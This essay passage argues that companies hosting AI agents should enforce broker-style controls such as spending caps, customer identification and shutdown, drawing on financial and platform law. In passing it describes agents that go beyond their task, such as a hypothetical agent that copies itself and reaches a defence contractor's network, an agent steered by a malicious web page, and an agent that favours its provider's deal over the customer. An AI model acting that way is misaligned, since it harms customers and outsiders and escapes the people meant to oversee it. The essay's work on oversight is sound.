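Suppose an agent buys paper for a dental practice. One company developed the AI model, and another built the agent by giving the model instructions and tools. The practice is the customer. A host runs the agent and sends the order to a shop's website.

Every order passes through a broker, which can refuse it and find out who the customer is. The broker earns more when customers trade more, and it can lose its licence. Other companies that host AI agents can be compared with brokers on these points.

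The model developer sees the model's input and output text, but it may not see what the agent's tools do next. If the customer runs a downloadable model, the developer sees nothing. The agent builder may have sold a finished program and have no further contact with it. The practice knows best what it wants, but leaving the controls to it would be the self-policing that the SEC rejected for brokers' customers. The shop can refuse an order, but it sees only what the agent does on its own site and may not realise that an agent is involved. The host is most like the broker, at least for the connections it supplies, although unlike a broker it usually has no licence.

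Real companies often combine these roles, so the comparison has to be made service by service.

| Question | Cloud service that rents out machines | Model provider's agent platform | Online marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does every action pass through it? | As network traffic, mostly encrypted | Yes, if the agent uses the platform's tools | Only purchases and sales on its own site |
| Can it refuse a single action? | Rarely, though it can shut down the machine | Yes | Yes |
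| Can it identify the customer? | It knows who pays for the machine | It knows the account holder, who may have customers too | It knows the account and the payment card |
| Does it earn more from more activity? | Yes, from machine time | Yes, from usage charges | Yes, from commissions |
| Does it have a licence to lose? | Usually not | Usually not | Usually not, apart from any payments business |

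The agent platform is the best match for the broker overall. The marketplace is a good match for a narrow class of actions, since each purchase has a price, a quantity and a seller, much like an order for shares. The cloud service is a poor match because it can't read an agent's purchases and so can't apply a $500 cap to them, though it could reasonably have a duty to shut down an agent in an emergency.

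When a company earns money from volume, its fees can pay for the checks, which is a reason to give it the duty. The same income is also a reason against doing so, and Wedbush's bonuses show why the checks shouldn't be left to the company's goodwill.

A company may also host only some of an agent's actions. If the dental practice's agent runs on a rented machine but sends email through a separate mail company, the mail company is the one that can refuse a message. It would make sense to give the duty to the last company that can refuse an action before it reaches an outsider. The SEC made a similar choice for chains of brokers.

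### When the law should hold a gatekeeper liable

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they didn't commit or mainly profit from but might have prevented. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are familiar examples. He thought gatekeeper liability was likely to succeed under these conditions:

- Practicable penalties on the wrongdoers fail to deter serious misconduct.
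- Gatekeepers have too little private reason to prevent it.
- Gatekeepers can prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go.
- Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

*Individuals as Gatekeepers Against Data Misuse* (Hu, 2021) uses a similar list to argue that individuals should sometimes have to protect other people's data. Hu also considers whether a gatekeeper could compensate victims.

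The example host, which hosts agents for 10,000 customers, meets some of these conditions better than others. Penalizing customers will do little to prevent their agents' mistakes, because customers don't intend the mistakes and may not know how to avoid them.

A host's own incentive to control its customers' agents depends on how much of the harm falls on the host. If an agent overspends on the host's card, the host may have to pay, and if an agent sends 50,000 unwanted emails, other mail companies may start blocking the host's messages. But if an agent floods a council's website with false complaints, nearly all the harm falls on others. Even a direct financial risk may not be enough to make hosts control agents, since some brokers offered naked access although they were answerable for every order.

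Reliable prevention is the hardest condition to meet. Traders can't reach an exchange without passing some broker's checks, but a host's customers can avoid its checks by running their agents on their own computers. A host duty would therefore do more to prevent accidents than deliberate abuse, because customers who don't expect an accident have no reason to avoid the checks.

The work involved in detection depends on what the host must detect. Adding up payments takes much less work than deciding whether an email is defamatory.

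There are precedents outside finance too. Van Loo (2020), in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability*, finds that US law already requires large companies to regulate third parties in areas such as environmental protection, employment and consumer protection. For example, oil firms must regulate their drilling contractors, and technology platforms the app developers they connect to consumers. The companies can be liable if they fail to enforce the law. So a company can have a duty to police others' conduct without holding a broker's licence, although none of these examples involves checking thousands of automated actions a minute.

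The legislature would also have to choose between making hosts pay for all the harm their customers' agents do and making them run controls. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) reviews research on this choice for employers and their staff. An employer that is liable regardless of fault may avoid monitoring, because what it discovers can help prove the case against it. Making the employer liable only if it fails to take reasonable steps removes this problem. But a careful employer then doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so it may engage in too much risky activity.

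The Market Access Rule requires brokers to take reasonable steps, and a duty modelled on it would require the same of hosts. But brokers were already responsible for their customers' orders, while hosts have no general responsibility for their customers' agents. A legislature would have to create that responsibility as well as require the controls.

### The case for borrowing from finance

*The Blueprint Already Exists*, an essay by ssavitt, argues that financial regulation has "imperfectly but operationally" solved the problem of accounting for decisions a machine made on someone's behalf. It matches four parts of that regulation with controls for AI agents.

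Brokers must seek the best available terms for a customer's order and be able to show how they did so. An agent's operator would record the information and instructions the agent had, the alternatives open to it and what it did. Brokers must also store their records in a form nobody can alter, and the operator would do the same, with enough detail to rerun the decision later. The equivalent of a clearing house, which stands between the buyer and seller of a security, would be a check that blocks any important action without a valid authorisation. The equivalent of market surveillance would be monitoring for agents that depart from their usual pattern of behaviour.

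The records would help in a dispute over whether an agent had followed its instructions. Rerunning the agent's decision might be less conclusive than the essay suggests, because language models can give different answers to the same input and developers eventually withdraw old models.

The gate is a good idea, but a clearing house is the wrong parallel for it. A clearing house steps in after two parties have agreed a trade, mainly to guarantee that both sides perform it. Pre-trade controls are much closer to what the essay proposes, yet it never mentions the Market Access Rule. The omission matters because the essay's gate checks only whether someone authorised an action. Supervisors at Morgan Stanley authorised both increases in Rochdale's credit limit, and the Citigroup trader was allowed to sell shares. A limit on the amount could have stopped both errors.

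The essay overstates the match between the two problems by calling it "exact", and it presents the gate as a business opportunity. The rule it leaves out provides a stronger argument for extending the duty to hosts. A broker doesn't need to see a customer's code, so a host wouldn't need to understand a customer's agent. A spending cap works the same way whether the agent is faulty, has a dishonest owner or is following instructions from a malicious web page.

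### Objections to a host duty

Share orders have fixed fields, such as quantity and price, which software can compare with a limit. An AI agent can do whatever its tools allow, and the checks used in place of a price limit can miss a single harmful email. This restricts how far the duty can extend, but payments, marketplace orders and recipient lists also have fixed fields. A legislature could apply the duty to those first and leave agents' other actions to other laws.

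A more awkward problem is that an agent can act through several hosts, none of which sees everything it does. If a customer uses four hosts with a $500 cap at each, the customer's agents can spend $2,000. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a man who lets an AI agent improve his home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and a crowd-sourced mapping service. Three months later, FBI agents tell him that his network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and no company admits that the agent that approved the connection was its own.

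Agents can also influence one another. *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that on platforms where agents deal mainly with other agents, nobody may be able to trace a harmful strategy to one person's choices. It argues that the platform's operator still chose to allow unrestricted contact between agents, and that a court could ask whether that choice was careful enough.

Brokers have the same blind spot, as the Rochdale fraud showed. Their limits are still worth having because each one reduces the total loss. Hosts could do better by sharing information. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, discusses a proposal for gatekeepers such as investment banks to report suspicious clients to a regulator in return for some immunity. He also suggests encouraging gatekeepers working on the same deal to pool what they know. But he shows that such immunity is hard to design, because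 broad immunity lets a gatekeeper report its suspicions and stop investigating, while narrow immunity gives it little reason to report. A shared list of suspect customers would also need a way for people to correct mistakes.

Most hosts have no licence, capital requirement or examiner. The lack of a capital requirement matters least, because a cap that blocks payments works regardless of the host's wealth. A regulator could also fine a host or order it to fix its controls without first licensing it. The lack of an examiner is more serious. Wedbush and Knight had examiners and signed annual certificates, but their controls were still inadequate. Asking unexamined hosts to certify themselves would probably achieve less. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubts that conventional monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. A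 blocking control avoids part of this problem because it can stop a payment without interpreting the agent's reasoning, but someone still has to check that the control exists.

Inspection also threatens privacy. *The New Gatekeepers*, another article by Van Loo, describes how US regulators require firms to write contracts that let them inspect third parties and act on any violations they find. It warns that a badly designed system creates "unaccountable authority". A host that had to look for every kind of harm would have to read its customers' letters, but one that only had to enforce caps could work from the amounts, recipients and message counts it mostly handles anyway. Even this information can be sensitive, since regular payments to a clinic reveal something about a person's health.

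Hosts might also use safety as an excuse to exclude agents that compete with their own. *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* describes the conflict of interest a dominant platform has when it competes with the businesses that depend on it. An agent platform that also sells a shopping agent could give rival agents lower caps or slower approvals.

The host's own agent may also fail to serve the customer. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of an agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and buys the more expensive one because its provider has a deal with the seller. Spending caps would not prevent this, and a duty to control agents would give the host another reason to keep customers on agents it had chosen.

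Websites that receive agents' requests have similar motives. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that they may protect themselves against fraud and overload, but argues that their restrictions should be proportionate to such concerns. It compares agents acting for a user to screen readers and ad blockers, which the law has long protected. The best safeguard would be for hosts to apply the same published limits to their own agents as to everyone else's, and to give a specific reason for each refusal.

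Such a safeguard would not help customers who are unprofitable to check. If a host earns $2 a month from a small customer and an identity check costs $50, the host needs more than two years to recover the cost. The duty would also cost small hosts more per customer. The SEC estimated a cost of $96,000 a year for a broker. At that rate, the example host would pay $9.60 per customer, and a host with 100 customers would pay $960. Lighter checks for agents with low caps would reduce the problem. Exempting all small hosts would be riskier, because careless customers might move to them.

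### Customers, developers and payment firms

The simplest alternative is to leave the duty with customers, which is broadly how Robinhood treats outside agents. Customers choose the agent and its task, so they should usually bear losses that affect only themselves. But a customer with $2,000 can't compensate many strangers, and an agent can do a lot of harm while its owner is asleep.

Developers can fix a fault that affects every agent using their model, which no host or customer can do. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, Transformer reported in December 2026. Liability would give developers a strong reason to make models safer before release, but it would be less effective against an ordinary mistake about one customer's wishes. The developer doesn't know that a particular dental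 practice normally spends $120 a week on supplies, and an order for $4,800 of paper might be sensible for a school district. Even a safer model needs a spending cap set for the particular customer, so developer liability is compatible with a host duty.

A payment firm may be better placed than the host to oversee an agent's purchases. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, an article on a blog for Bank of England staff, Denton (2025) notes that payments are easy to measure and pass through a few firms that can block them. He suggests registering the wallets that agents control, capping their value or volume, and preparing to cut off agents in dangerous situations. These measures can be reversed if fears about agents prove exaggerated. A payment network can also see an agent's purchases through several hosts, if it can tell that they come from the same agent or customer.

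Denton acknowledges that agents could use cryptocurrency, although they would often need a regulated firm to convert it into ordinary money. His claim that agents without financial access can't act at a meaningful scale is too strong, because sending emails and deleting files cost almost nothing. Payment firms could take over the spending cap, but hosts would still have to deal with actions that involve no payment.

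### Registered and certified agents

Other proposals attach the duty to the agent's identity. *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents casually wreaking economic havoc* (Hadfield, 2024) compares agents to companies, which must register a name, an address and someone who can be sued. Hadfield proposes that agents register before transacting online, and that anyone dealing with them verify the registration, as banks do with companies. A named person or business would be legally responsible for each agent. She also suggests that agents may eventually need to be directly liable and have enough assets to pay damages.

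Arbel and colleagues develop this last idea into the "A-corp", a company that AI agents run and identifiable people own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would need a secure digital certificate, and an AI manager could give subordinate agents permission to use the certificate for particular tasks. A court could then trace an action to the owners, who might be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. The proposal also relies on the agents' interests. An agent that needs the A-corp's money and computing power to pursue its goals would have a reason to be careful, because paying damages would leave the A-corp with less of both.

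This depends on agents responding to penalties roughly as companies do. We can be much less certain of that than of a payment system refusing a $600 purchase when the cap is $500. An A-corp, like the traders Yadav describes, could also do more damage than it could pay for.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether a user's agent may operate the user's account on a website. They model a bargain between the user, the agent's provider and the website, who all invest before knowing its outcome. If the website can block the agent at any time, the user and provider have little reason to invest in the agent. If the user always decides, the provider invests too little in safety because others bear some of the harm.

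Zhang and Xu's compromise, certified delegation, protects an agent's access to a website only while the agent meets verifiable standards. These include the user's authorisation, limits on how often the agent sends requests and a record that others can audit. The website may still refuse uncertified agents. The simulations favour this compromise under assumed values, but Zhang and Xu do not present them as estimates of any real dispute.

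None of these schemes replaces a control that blocks actions, because a registered agent with a responsible owner can still order 60 boxes of paper instead of $60 worth. But certification could fix the main weakness of a host duty: customers can avoid it by running agents at home. If large websites had to admit agents from hosts with approved controls, and could turn away the rest, customers would have a reason to use those hosts. Brokers' customers accept checks for much the same reason. People who run agents themselves would have less freedom, so they would need an affordable way to get certified.

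### Regulation AT and the cost of several layers

If each company in the chain can prevent some of the harm, a legislature might want to require all of them to run controls. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, proposed something similar in November 2015. Its Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT) would have required risk controls at the trading firm, at the clearing firm that guarantees its trades, and at the exchange.

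Such layers make engineering sense because if three independent controls each miss one faulty order in 100, only one in a million gets past all three. But real controls are rarely independent, because firms may buy the same software or make the same assumption about normal trading.

Because of the layers, three groups of firms could complain about the cost, and each could point out that another group already ran similar checks. Some trading firms would have had to register with the CFTC for the first time. The most contested provision would have let the CFTC and the Justice Department inspect a firm's source code without a subpoena, and trading firms regard their code as their most valuable secret.

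In November 2016 the CFTC reduced the three layers to two, exempted firms that traded less and made it harder for its staff to demand code. It still withdrew the proposal in June 2020 and proposed broad principles for exchanges instead.

It is impossible to say how much the layers alone contributed to the failure, because there was also a dispute over code and the CFTC's leadership had changed after the 2016 election. Still, the Market Access Rule survived, and it made one firm responsible for each order and did not demand customers' code. A host duty modeled on it would have fewer opponents than one that also bound developers, builders and websites. It would also leave less doubt about whom to blame. Tuch sees that problem when several gatekeepers work on one transaction and leave gaps between them.

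### Immunity for hosts, and the EU's AI Act

US law has mostly taken the opposite approach to internet companies. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* explains that the US could regulate the internet lightly and still curb the worst harms because intermediaries that carried or hosted content could act against those harms. Making these companies liable for everything users wrote might have led them to delete much harmless speech.

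The argument is weaker for agents. *Operational Agency* notes that immunity protects human expression, whereas agents are not legal persons with views to express. Many of their actions, such as buying paper, are not speech in any ordinary sense. The text an agent writes is a harder case. According to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), it is unclear whether agents that combine other people's content and present it to users would count as platforms, which may have immunity, or as publishers, which may not.

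A duty to refuse transactions has a reasonable chance of falling outside Section 230. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld a Santa Monica ordinance that barred sites such as Airbnb from completing bookings for homes missing from the city's register. The court held that Section 230 didn't protect the sites because the ordinance concerned the bookings and didn't require the sites to monitor or remove what owners had written. A cap on agents' purchases would work similarly, but a duty to block harmful emails would be much more vulnerable to a Section 230 challenge.

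In the EU, the Digital Services Act protects a hosting company from liability for illegal material that users store with it, if the company doesn't know about the material or removes it promptly once it finds out. The Act also bars governments from imposing a general obligation on hosts to monitor what users store or send. A European duty on companies that host AI agents would therefore have to focus on specific limits, because a requirement to search all agents' messages for signs of harm would probably be unlawful. The Act does require online marketplaces to collect traders' names, addresses and payment details before letting them sell to consumers, so European law already includes some vetting by hosts.

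The EU's AI Act places few duties on a company that only hosts an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act does not define "agent" but that agents fall within its definition of an AI system. The Act gives separate duties to the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of the system built on it, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. A company that only hosts customers' agents need not be any of these.

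A host that also offers an agent under its own name can become the provider, and one that uses the agent in its own business is a deployer. A company that supplies tools or services for a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical help it will give. This duty to cooperate doesn't require the host to check each of the agent's actions.

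Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents. They advise providers to start by listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects. They also discuss restricting an agent's privileges through controls outside the model, which is how a host would enforce a cap. The EU could therefore base a host duty partly on measures it already expects of some providers, but it would have to add hosts to the list of responsible companies.

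### The smallest duty a host could have

The broker precedent is strongest for actions that pass through a connection the host controls, that software can count or add up, and that could harm outsiders before a person could react. The host would need to know which customer was responsible for each agent. It would set limits on these actions that neither the customer nor the agent could raise, and it would be able to cut off one agent or all of them. It would also record the limits, any changes to them and the actions it refused.

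The controls should fail safely. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes OpenShell, a program from the chip company NVIDIA that runs agents in a closed environment and freezes an agent if its supervisor disconnects. Similarly, purchases should stop when the system that totals them is unavailable.

| Agent's action | Would the duty cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paying from an account or card that the host supplies | Yes | The host can add up the payments and refuse one |
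| Sending bulk email through the host's mail server | Yes | The host can count recipients without reading the messages |
| Submitting forms to outside websites through the host's browser | Yes, but only the number | The host can stop a flood but not one false report |
| Emailing a confidential document to the wrong person | No | The host would have to read and judge the document |
| Changing the customer's own files | No | The customer bears most of the harm and can ask for other safeguards |
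| Acting from a rented machine that the customer controls | No, except for emergency shutdown | The cloud service can seldom refuse a single action |

If a payment firm already enforces a suitable cap for each agent, the host could rely on that cap after testing it. The host would still be responsible, as a broker is when it uses an exchange's controls.

The host would not have to test the model, approve the customer's purpose in detail or repay every loss. If an agent with a $500 cap bought $400 of the wrong paper, the host would have done its duty, and the practice would have to take up the mistake with the shop or the agent's builder. If the agent spent $5,000 because the host had never connected the cap to its payment system, a regulator could penalise the host even if the practice got its money back.
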